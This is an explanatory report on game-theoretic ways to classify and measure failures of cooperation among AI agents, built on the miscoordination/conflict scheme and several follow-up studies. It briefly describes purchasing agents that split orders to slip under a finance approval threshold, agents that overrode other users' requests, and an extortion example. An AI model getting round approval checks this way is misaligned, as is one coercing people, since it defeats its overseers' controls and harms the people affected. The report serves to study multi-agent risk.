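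But the report also describes agents with "(approximately)" the same objectives, and says miscoordination can occur wherever there is a substantial element of common interest. Its example is two self-driving cars with different owners. Each might gain a little from risky overtaking, but a collision would be so much worse for both that their goals are close enough to identical.

This makes the categories overlap. The cars share an interest in avoiding a collision but have conflicting interests over who gets ahead, so strictly speaking they are in a mixed-motive game. A collision is bad for both and therefore inefficient. It counts as miscoordination under the relaxed definition and as conflict under the other definition.

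A defender of the scheme can reply that the approximation does no harm when the disagreement is small. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge. The one that crosses first gets 100, the other gets 99, and both get 0 if they collide. Each car loses 99 or 100 in a collision, depending on which crossing order we compare it with. These figures are so close that the cars almost share a single best outcome. For the two friends, the corresponding figures are 1 and 2, so the choice of comparison matters.

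The reply works, but it depends on how close the cars' objectives must be to count as approximately the same. If the second car has to wait for a long convoy and gets 60 instead of 99, it is unclear whether their objectives still qualify. Hammond and colleagues give no cut-off, just as Lewis gave none for his similar test. The prediction about capabilities also becomes a matter of degree. If better communication fixes miscoordination but not conflict, it should presumably fix most of the trouble at the first bridge and less of it at the second. Making that prediction precise requires some measure of how far interests diverge, which the spectrum is supposed to provide.

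This matters mostly because some of the agents now coming into use are near the border, unlike a single owner's warehouse robots and hostile states, which are clearly on opposite sides of it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several simulated users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

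The users' wishes differed in both arrangements, so those differences alone can't explain why separate agents did worse. They may have done worse partly because each took its own user's side, and some agents did override other users' requests. But some of the failure looks like plain miscoordination. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. In the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

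An order that fails because of an unread message is hard to classify. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the 2025 scheme, described conflict as failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". By that description the failed order isn't conflict, because differing goals didn't cause the failure. But the formal definition requires only that the agents have different goals and reach an outcome that all of them could have improved on, whatever the cause. The failed order meets both conditions, so it counts as conflict under the formal definition.

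### From war to overfishing

"Conflict" in the 2025 scheme includes warfare and lawsuits, but also overfishing and races between governments to weaken their laws. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people often use the word more narrowly. They chose it over "cooperation failure" because that phrase would also cover miscoordination.

This explains the word but not why such different things should share a category. In each case, everyone involved could have done better, which is a good reason to study them together if one is interested in missed gains. The grouping is less helpful to someone who has to prevent them. People who take too many fish need not wish each other any harm, and a limit on the catch may be all they need. The definition is also very broad. Under it, two companies that sign a good contract after a week of unnecessary haggling were in conflict, because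 both could have been better off.

In another respect, the definition is too narrow to cover all of its own examples. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict. But suppose an AI agent threatens to publish someone's private messages, the victim pays, and the messages stay private. The payment only transfers money, so the outcome is efficient and, under the definition, no conflict has taken place. The extortion would count as conflict only if it wasted something, such as the resources spent stealing the messages.

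The two kinds of failure also share a cause. In their discussion of miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues explain that agents may choose incompatible strategies because a game has many solutions, and they mention both common-interest and mixed-motive games. Under conflict, they list a "multiplicity of potential solutions" as one possible cause and refer the reader back to miscoordination. Two parties who each demand 60 per cent of a resource have chosen incompatible strategies, just like two drivers who pick different sides of the road, but the two parties also prefer different solutions. The report later refers to "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings", a phrase that contradicts the strict definition but fits the relaxed one.

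The report's scheme already accounts for this sort of objection. Besides the kinds of failure, it includes seven *risk factors*, which are mechanisms that can produce failures and are largely independent of what the agents want. One is that some agents know things that others don't, and another is that agents can't make promises others will believe. In one of the report's illustrations, hidden information starts a conflict, the agents' reactions to each other escalate it, and a lack of trust keeps them from ending it. On this view, two kinds of failure can share a cause and still be distinct, just as one virus can cause two different diseases.

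The disease analogy holds only if the kinds of failure differ in ways that affect how to fix them, and the risk factors weaken the case that they do. If hidden information causes trouble whether or not agents share a goal, an engineer may learn more from knowing that information is missing than from knowing which kind of failure resulted. Goals still matter when choosing a fix, because agents with the same goal will share what they know if they can, while agents with different goals may need a reason to share it or a way to prove that it is true.

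### Mixed motives in other risk reports

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, took up the 2025 scheme within months and rearranged it. They wrote for organisations that control all the agents they use. Their list has six kinds of failure:

- an error by one agent spreads to others;
- agents misunderstand each other;
- agents built on the same model make the same mistakes;
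- agents reinforce each other's errors in order to agree;
- agents misjudge what others know or will do;
- agents pursue separate objectives at the group's expense, which Reid and colleagues call "mixed motive dynamics".

This list mainly contrasts agents that "fail incompetently" because they are unreliable with agents that "fail competently" because they are good at pursuing the wrong thing. Its main example of competent failure is mixed motives, and it groups miscoordination, conflict and collusion under that heading as possible results.

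Reid and colleagues illustrate mixed motives with a shop that has two purchasing agents. One has to keep products in stock, and the other has to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The first builds up three months of stock. The second delays the orders, so the first marks every order as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The shop loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products while overstocking others.

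Hammond and colleagues suggest that common-interest settings may be most likely to arise where one owner deploys several agents for a joint task. Here one company owns both agents, but it has created a mixed-motive game by giving each its own target, so whether their interests align depends more on what their instructions reward than on who owns them.

In a second example, a shop's sales agent predicts that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300 per cent, so the inventory agent orders a huge number. The pricing agent, which has seen the same forecast, raises the price by 250 per cent, and customers stop buying. Reid and colleagues attribute this to agents misjudging each other, since neither considered what the other would do. To classify the failure, Hammond and colleagues would first need to know what the agents wanted. It was miscoordination if both were trying to maximise the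 shop's profit, but conflict if one wanted full shelves and the other wanted high margins. In either case, the shop would be left with the same unsold consoles, and making the two agents consult each other might have prevented this.

Reid and colleagues use "miscoordination" differently from Hammond and colleagues. They apply it to agents that settle into behaviour that is stable for each of them but bad for the group. That describes the two network users who both run defective software, a case Hammond and colleagues would call conflict. Reid and colleagues also propose checking whether agents reach efficient compromises, but they warn that in real problems nobody may know what the efficient solutions are. The warning also applies to the 2025 definition of conflict, because nobody can show that agents missed a better outcome without knowing of one.

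Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources later commissioned a second study from the same organisation, Gradient Institute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) organises its material by who governs the agents. It has two categories for systems under a single organisation: miscoordination between cooperating agents, and the spread of errors, false beliefs, private data or malicious instructions from one agent to another. Later chapters add more categories. The shop's two purchasing agents don't fit easily into either of the first two categories, since they understood each other's moves well enough and no error spread between them.

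Other work from 2026 is divided. Like *Institutional AI*, the law article *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) keeps miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but with looser definitions. A failure between agents is miscoordination if their objectives are "shared or aligned", and conflict if they can't reach an outcome acceptable to both. This definition of conflict fits ordinary speech better, since two companies that sign a contract after too much haggling are no longer in conflict. But it drops the efficiency test, so a settlement both sides accept doesn't count as conflict even if it wastes much of what they could have had.

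Some authors have no separate category for conflict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites Hammond and colleagues for their risk factors, then lists collusion, spreading failures, information leaks, harmful group behaviour that nobody designed, and coordination failures. It says coordination failures happen when agents "work at cross-purposes", which could describe either miscoordination or conflict. Anthropic's grouping of coordination failures, collusion and sabotage doesn't follow the report's split either.

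Failures can also be sorted by criteria other than the agents' objectives. A second 2026 paper called *Institutional AI*, on collusion between sellers, contrasts the incentive-based scheme with one that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They used more than 1,600 annotated records of AI agents at work to identify 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents at odds with each other, and faulty checking or stopping. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems instead sort failures by the structure of the interaction, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* (2026). Two of their patterns can occur whatever the agents' objectives are: a decline in quality when agents learn from each other's output, and an echo chamber in which agents keep confirming the same few signals.

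In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), AI agents draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but many withdrawals together empty the reserve and leave less for everyone later. The paper calls this a coordination failure and connects it with miscoordination, while Hammond and colleagues class the depletion of a common resource as conflict. The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. If each agent would gain by taking less but hasn't noticed, better information might be enough to save the reserve. But if each gains by taking more whatever the others do, the agents can understand the problem and still drain the reserve, and only a limit or a penalty will change what they do.

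## The case for dividing mixed-motive games further

Agents that drain a shared reserve may need different remedies in different cases, but Hammond and colleagues would call every such failure "conflict", and all of them belong somewhere in the middle of the 2020 agenda's spectrum. On a third view, neither scheme is detailed enough, because mixed-motive games pose several different problems rather than different degrees of the same one.

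Some of the best support for this view comes from the 2020 agenda. Dafoe and colleagues used four small games to explain which abilities cooperation requires. All four are mixed by Schelling's test, but each has a different obstacle to cooperation.

### Four games and their obstacles

In the *one-sided assurance game*, two researchers each choose between problems C and D. Anna is happy to work on either as long as Ben works on the same one. Ben prefers C whatever Anna does.

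| | Ben: C | Ben: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Anna: D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both to work on C, which is also the best outcome for both. But Anna may not know what Ben prefers. If she thinks there is more than a 48 per cent chance that he will choose D, she should choose D herself, and they end up working apart. The obstacle is uncertainty about preferences, which *understanding* can remove. Once Anna knows Ben's payoffs, she can work out that he will choose C.

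In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can hunt hares alone.

| | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Anna: hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Here Anna can know Ben's payoffs and still not know what he will do, because the game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. She should hunt stag only if she is more than 55 per cent sure that he will. The obstacle is each hunter's fear that the other will hunt hare, which *communication* can remove. If Anna says "stag" and Ben believes her, he will hunt stag, which gives her a reason to hunt stag too. She also has no reason to lie, since if she hunts hare she gets 0 whatever Ben does.

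In *Chicken*, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve.

| | Ben: swerve | Ben: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: swerve** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Anna: straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, each tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve, so they crash one time in four. Talking may not help, because if Anna announces that she will drive straight, Ben can pretend not to have heard. The agenda's remedy is *commitment*. If Anna can prove that she can't swerve, Ben's best response is to swerve. This prevents the crash but gives the better outcome to whoever commits first, and if both commit at once, they crash.

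The fourth game is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which has the same structure as the network game.

| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Anna: defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains 0.5 by defecting, whatever the other does. To overcome this temptation, players may need *institutions*, which Dafoe and colleagues define broadly as sets of rules that structure behaviour. A fine of more than 0.5 for defecting would be enough. If the players may meet again, each could also deter defection by threatening to defect forever once the other has defected. With these payoffs, the threat works if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one.

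Some remedies also work in games other than the ones they are paired with. Commitment works in the Prisoner's Dilemma when one player can promise to cooperate only if the other does, and a rule about who gives way would settle Chicken. But the pairing shows that Dafoe and colleagues never relied on the spectrum alone. They used the spectrum to describe how far interests diverge, and the games to describe what the parties need to cooperate.

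### The same obstacles elsewhere on the line

Someone who prefers a single spectrum could reply that the four games differ in how much conflict they contain. In the first two, both players like the same outcome best, while in the last two, each does best at the other's expense. Perhaps understanding and talk are enough when there is little conflict, and stronger remedies are needed as it grows.

Two other games count against this. In Lewis's game with a possible payoff of −26, both players receive the same payoff in every cell, yet Anna needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that Ben will do his part before she risks the better option. The fear that deters players from cooperating in a stag hunt can therefore be stronger in a game with no conflict of interest.

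Temptation can also occur close to the cooperative end. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they chose the same quality. This is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma.

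If both agents choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by switching to 6. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but either could get 9 by switching to 5. An agent can gain this way at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2. With a thousand levels, the bonus would be trivial compared with the quality at stake, and the agents' interests would be almost perfectly aligned, but the only equilibrium would still be 0.

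This result is about equilibria, and agents that stop partway through the reasoning could do much better. However, Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own payoff, to end up at 0. If they are right, a small divergence of interests can cause a very large loss.

### Bargaining problems

A year after the agenda appeared, its lead author, Allan Dafoe, co-wrote *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which divides games by their efficient equilibria. The paper defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. All the players want to reach one of these equilibria, but they disagree about which.

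The two friends who want to meet have a bargaining problem. The Stag Hunt isn't a bargaining problem because it has only one efficient equilibrium, and a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one because it has none. Chicken fits the definition, but it differs from the friends' game when both players give way. Both drivers can swerve and still reach an efficient outcome, whereas the friends miss each other if each goes to the place the other prefers.

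Some bargaining problems have an obvious solution. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game *symmetric* if, for every pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach the same pair swapped. In their example, two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Going to Bach together gives them 3 and 2, going to Stravinsky together gives them 2 and 3, and going separately gives them nothing. They can choose the concert by tossing a fair coin that both can see, which gives each 2.5 on average. The coin toss is a *focal point*, a solution that stands out to both players, and it is fair by every standard that treats them alike.

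Without the shared coin, the equilibrium that treats the players alike is for each to choose their own favourite concert with probability 3/5. Each player then averages only 1.2, which is less than the 2 they would get by joining the other player at that player's favourite concert.

In an *asymmetric* game, there may be no obvious solution even with a coin.

| | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
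| **Anna: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *welfare function* is a rule that scores outcomes for the group as a whole. Adding the payoffs favours Bach, with a total of 5 rather than 4. Scoring by the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky, where that payoff is 2 rather than 1. Multiplying the payoffs, a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed, favours tossing a coin, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

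Fairness can still rule out some solutions. If one equilibrium gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would rank the second higher. But each of the three solutions to the concert game follows from a reasonable principle. Suppose one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help whoever is worse off. Each agent would cooperate perfectly with a copy of itself, but if paired with each other, they would go to different concerts. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*.

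The example depends on comparing Anna's payoffs with Ben's. Halving all of Anna's payoffs, which game theory permits, turns the table into the friends' game, with 2 and 1 at one meeting and 1 and 2 at the other. The coin toss is then the obvious solution. Nash's rule selects it in both versions, while the other two rules give different solutions before and after the change. This weakens the example but not the general point. People do compare payoffs in money or hours of work, and they disagree about how to share them. Some games also stay asymmetric under any rescaling, such as one that pays 4 and 1 at one meeting and 3 and 2 at the other.

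### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues used four environments to test whether learning agents have this problem. The environments differ in whether an agent can gain by defecting and whether the agents face an asymmetric bargaining problem.

| Environment | Temptation to defect | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
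| Repeated asymmetric concert game | No | Yes |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In the bargaining version, two coins appear at a time. One is a joint coin, which the agents can collect only by reaching it together and which is worth more to one agent than to the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the second coin. The agents earn the highest total by always collecting the joint coin, but their rewards are more equal if the agent that gains less from joint coins sometimes collects its own coin instead.

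The experiments used two learning methods. In the first, called LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns, and has no explicit standard of fairness. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, the agent learns a cooperative strategy based on a given welfare function and switches to punishment when it detects defection. The welfare function was either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

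They then compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining environments, separately trained pairs did slightly worse than pairs trained together when both agents had the same standard, and much worse when their standards differed.

The following table gives the scores of separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game, where 0 means cooperation broke down and 1 means the result was the best possible by at least one of the two standards.

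| | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards of fairness scored 0.12 with the standards assigned one way and 0.92 with them reversed, so a difference in standards isn't enough to cause failure. Cooperation probably broke down when the agent that gained less from joint coins also cared about equality, because it took coins alone and its partner punished it for defecting. With the standards reversed, the agent that gained less would have asked for nothing extra, so its partner would have had nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues did find that agents sometimes mistook moves based on another fair standard for defection.

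Stastny and colleagues call the agents marked "either" *norm-adaptive*. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following the other acceptable standard. If so, it picks a standard again at random instead of punishing. Making one agent norm-adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's standard. Each designer would therefore like the other to build the flexible agent, which puts the designers in something like a game of Chicken. If both build stubborn agents, neither agent can do better than it would have done by giving in. For example, if Ben insists on Stravinsky, Anna cannot gain by insisting on Bach, because both going to Stravinsky is an equilibrium. When both insist, Anna can get at most 2 on average and Ben at most 1.

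The evidence is stronger for the tit-for-tat agents than for LOLA. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned a fairly equal arrangement. The experimenters treated those slightly closer to the highest total as having a different standard, and found that pairing agents from the two groups caused little extra failure. They also discarded some training runs, including those in which agents meant to maximise the total in the concert game learned the equal outcome instead. All the agents were simple programs, and only some used neural networks. They had access to each other's payoffs and couldn't discuss terms. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often today's language-model agents, which can negotiate in words, would fail in this way.

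Even so, the results are hard to explain with a single spectrum from common to conflicting interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Anna and Ben agree about which outcome is better in only one of the six possible pairs of outcomes. In the asymmetric concert game, they agree about four pairs, disagree about one, and are both indifferent about the last. By that count, the concert game has far more common interest, yet separately trained agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and often failed to in the concert game. This is probably because the games were repeated. The threat of punishment in later rounds can make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't settle which concert the players should attend.

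### Coordination and collaboration between states

Researchers in international relations had debated a similar division since the 1980s. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished two reasons why independent states set up *regimes*, by which he meant arrangements for making decisions jointly.

In a *dilemma of common interests*, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, states that each act in their own interest reach an outcome they all dislike. To avoid this, they need to collaborate, which requires ways to detect cheating and make states comply. Stein's examples include arms limitation agreements and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided the market among exporters.

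In a *dilemma of common aversions*, states want to avoid the same outcome but may disagree about which alternative is best. They only need to coordinate. Stein's examples include product standards and conventions for radio and air traffic. He argued that such agreements enforce themselves, because a state that breaks one immediately harms itself. For example, an airline whose pilots ignored air traffic conventions would endanger its own planes.

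Stein's own notes show that two types are too few. He described extradition treaties as possible "assurance regimes", which states need only because they are unsure of each other's preferences. He also thought that states could solve Chicken either by coordinating on one of the two equilibria or by collaborating on the outcome in which both swerve, though collaborating would require protection against cheating.

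His later book, *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), places dilemmas of choice between two simpler situations. He argues that the payoffs alone explain what happens when interests are completely opposed or largely in agreement. This is true of the book's two examples, because each state has a best choice whatever the other does. But in the driving game, interests agree completely and the payoffs still don't settle which side of the road to choose, so the ends of the spectrum also contain different problems.

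In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) objected to treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and showed that coordination problems can have very different properties. Other researchers later debated which type was more common. Kenneth Oye placed several two-by-two games on a rough scale by how much each favoured cooperation.

### Bargaining first, enforcement second

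The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued against classifying problems as either coordination or collaboration. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and states prefer different ones, so they have to bargain. Once they agree, they usually have some reason to cheat, so they also have to enforce the treaty. On this view, researchers who asked whether coordination or collaboration was more common were usually comparing two phases of the same problem.

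Fearon built a model to show how the phases interact. Two states must choose between two deals. A deal z, between 0 and 1, is worth z per year to the first state and 1 − z to the second. The first state prefers deal x, and the second prefers a lower deal, y. Each holds out until one gives in, and meanwhile they pay yearly costs c₁ and c₂ for not cooperating. After that they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the deal sets the payoffs for mutual cooperation. If both deals are enforceable and the states don't agree at once, the expected delay is

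(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where r is the rate at which the states discount the future. Suppose the deals are 0.7 and 0.3 and each state's cost is 0.2 per year. If r is 10 per cent, the expected delay is four years. If it is 5 per cent, so that the states care more about the future, the delay is eight years.

Earlier theorists had argued that caring about the future helps cooperation because it makes the threat of retaliation more serious. Fearon agrees that it makes agreements easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes states bargain harder, because a better deal is worth more to them and they lose less by waiting. Snidal had raised this possibility in 1985 but expected the stability of coordination to matter more. Fearon's result covers only equilibria with some chance of delay, and the model allows just two deals, while real negotiators can usually find something in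 between.

The model also suggests a reason to be careful with evidence about whether bargaining or enforcement problems are more common. States that don't expect to be able to enforce any agreement have no reason to negotiate seriously. Researchers who study serious negotiations will therefore mostly see cases in which enforcement was manageable, so bargaining will look like the greater obstacle.

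Fearon's argument counts against a scale like Oye's, since a longer future makes enforcement easier but bargaining harder. But it is compatible with degrees of conflict within the bargaining phase. If the two deals are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected delay at a discount rate of 10 per cent falls from four years to about 20 months. Once we know that the parties are stuck on the terms, the distance between their preferred deals is therefore useful information.

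The dispute also bears on the 2025 report's division into miscoordination and conflict. Stein's distinction would split "conflict" in two, because the category covers both states that can't agree how to share radio frequencies and states that cheat on an arms treaty. Fearon's view implies that a single treaty can fail in either way, during negotiation because neither side will accept the other's terms, or after agreement because one side breaks them. A label for the failure would then have to identify the stage at which it happened as well as the kind of game.

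Fearon's phases also overlap more than his model suggests. He notes that almost any mixed-motive game can become a bargaining problem if it is repeated without end. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, Ben might put up with Anna defecting every third round. She would average about 1.17 per round and he would average 0.5, still more than he would get from mutual defection. Equal cooperation is the obvious alternative in a symmetric game, but both arrangements are efficient.

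States usually negotiate a treaty before they have to enforce it, so they can distinguish an objection to the terms from a breach of them. The agents in the bargaining Coin Game could not negotiate, so they could express a view about fair terms only through how they played. A partner with a different standard of fairness could mistake that for cheating.

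## Can a game's place on the spectrum be measured?

A spectrum needs a way to order the games between its ends. Dafoe and colleagues describe interests that agree to varying extents, and Hammond and colleagues describe objectives that are approximately the same, but neither document gives a formula for the degree of agreement.

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner posed the open problem of how to measure the alignment between players in a game. Players are fully aligned if they always receive the same payoff and fully misaligned if the game is constant-sum, but the problem is what number to give a payoff table in between, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Turner suggested that rescaling one player's payoffs shouldn't change the number, since the scale is arbitrary. He thought the number would probably have to depend on how the players choose as well as on the table.

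### Payoff correlation

An obvious candidate measure is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes. It is 1 when the payoffs rise and fall in exact proportion, and −1 when one rises in exact proportion as the other falls.

The four outcomes of the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma pay (1, 1), (−0.5, 1.5), (1.5, −0.5) and (0, 0). Each player's average is 0.5. Anna's payoffs differ from her average by 0.5, −1, 1 and −0.5, and Ben's differ from his by 0.5, 1, −1 and −0.5. If we multiply each pair of differences and add the results, we get −1.5. If we square each player's differences and add them, we get 2.5 for both. The correlation is −1.5 divided by 2.5, or −0.60. (When the two sums of squares differ, we divide by the square root of their product.)

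The same calculation gives 0.20 for Chicken, 0.33 for the one-sided assurance game and 0.41 for the Stag Hunt. The agenda lists only the payoffs. The correlations are this report's own calculations, and so are the scores below for particular games, except the few attributed to a source.

Correlation passes Turner's test about rescaling. The network game has the same correlation as the agenda's dilemma, −0.60, because adding 3 to all its payoffs and halving the results turns it into that dilemma. The order of the four games also looks sensible, although the friends who prefer different meeting places, with a correlation of 0.64, are placed closer to pure common interest than the stag hunters, who agree about the best outcome. The friends' correlation is higher because they suffer equally whenever they miss each other, while a hunter whose partner goes after hares suffers alone.

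A more serious weakness is that correlation ignores which choices lead to which payoffs. The table below has the same four pairs of payoffs as the dilemma, but in different cells.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: bottom** | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Ben does better with left whatever Anna does. Anna can work this out, so she chooses top and gets 1 instead of −0.5. The only equilibrium is the efficient outcome (1, 1), yet the correlation is still −0.60. Correlation therefore doesn't distinguish a game in which self-interest ruins the result from one in which it produces the best result.

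Correlation also counts options that nobody would choose. Suppose each player in the dilemma gains a third option, sabotage, which leaves both players with −10 if one of them chooses it and −11 if both do. Neither has any reason to choose it, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But five of the nine outcomes are now terrible for both, so the correlation jumps from −0.60 to 0.98. We could leave out outcomes that players would never reach, but we would then need a theory of how they play before we could measure how far their interests agree.

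Changing the payoffs can even turn the dilemma into a game of pure common interest without changing either player's incentives. Marris and colleagues study changes to payoffs that preserve each player's preferences among responses to the others' choices. One such change adds 2 to Anna's payoff whenever Ben defects, and 2 to Ben's whenever Anna defects. Neither player controls their own bonus, so each still gains 0.5 by defecting. But the payoffs are now (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2), so the correlation is 1 and both players do best when both defect.

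The correlation between players' payoffs is more informative about large collections of games than about single games. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) examines games with random payoffs that are equally correlated between every pair of players. If the correlation stays clearly above zero as the number of players grows, the probability that a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises approaches 1. Among the ranked two-by-two games, such equilibria are also most common when the players' rankings are identical and least common when they are reversed. An equilibrium can still be bad for the players, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

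### A team game and a zero-sum game

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai took a different approach in 2013, splitting any two-player game into two simpler ones. If Anna's payoff is A and Ben's is B, each player receives (A + B)/2 in a *team game*. In a *zero-sum game*, Anna receives (A − B)/2 and Ben receives (B − A)/2. Each player's payoffs from the two games add up to their original payoff. The dilemma splits as follows.

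| Outcome | Original game | Team game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Only Ben defects | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 1 |
| Only Anna defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna loses 0.5 in the team game by defecting and gains 1 in the zero-sum game, so her temptation to defect is 0.5. In the rearranged game, neither player can gain in either part by moving away from (1, 1). The split therefore shows a difference that correlation does not show, because it takes into account which choices produce which payoffs.

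To place a game on a line, though, we have to reduce the two tables to one number. A natural choice is the zero-sum game's share of the total variation in payoffs, with variation measured by squared differences from the average. In the dilemma, Anna's squared differences add up to 2 in the zero-sum game and 0.5 in the team game, so the share is 80 per cent. It is 40 per cent for Chicken, 34 per cent for the assurance game and 30 per cent for the Stag Hunt. But when both players' payoffs vary equally, this share equals (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between their payoffs. The rearranged dilemma also gets 80 per cent, so reducing the tables to one number loses the advantage of the split.

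The split also fails Turner's test. Doubling Ben's payoffs in the dilemma doesn't change the strategic problem, but it lowers the zero-sum share from 80 to 74 per cent. If we multiply his payoffs by four, mutual cooperation is no longer the best outcome of the team game, because it gives each player 2.5, while Anna cooperating and Ben defecting gives each 2.75.

Matching pennies is a more extreme case. If we triple Ben's payoffs, the payoffs become (1, −3) when Anna wins and (−1, 3) when Ben wins. This introduces a team game in which both players get 1 if Ben wins and −1 if Anna wins. The zero-sum share is 80 per cent, the same as in the dilemma, even though one player's gain is still always the other's loss.

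The split is reasonable for players who can pay each other, and Kalai and Kalai developed it for them. If the game is played for pounds, tripling Ben's payoffs raises the stakes for him and makes a deal worthwhile. Anna could let him win in return for £2, which would leave both of them £1 better off than if they hadn't played. The team game describes this deal. The split is much less useful for AI agents that can't make payments, or whose payoffs are training rewards on unrelated scales.

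Some researchers build the mixture into each agent's payoff instead. In a survey of language-model agents, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the three classes of game and write a mixed-motive payoff as

α × private payoff + (1 − α) × shared team payoff

where α runs from 0 to 1 and expresses the agent's self-interest. If α is 0 for everyone, the agents have purely common interests. But an α of 1 doesn't imply pure conflict, because the private payoffs may coincide. Two drivers who care only about their own safety have an α of 1 and still both want to keep to the same side of the road. The number describes how selfish an agent is, not how far its interests clash with anyone else's.

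### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how much players would have to care about the group before a good outcome became stable. It adds α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

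In the dilemma, the total payoff is highest, at 2, when both cooperate. If Anna defects, she gains 0.5 but the total falls by 1. She has no reason to defect once α × 1 is at least 0.5, so the selfishness level is 0.5. At that level, her own payoff counts three times as much to her as Ben's. The result would be the same if each player gave the other a quarter of their payoff.

Because the calculation is based on what a player gains by switching, it works in several cases where correlation fails. The rearranged dilemma has a selfishness level of 0. Adding the sabotage option to the original dilemma leaves its level at 0.5.

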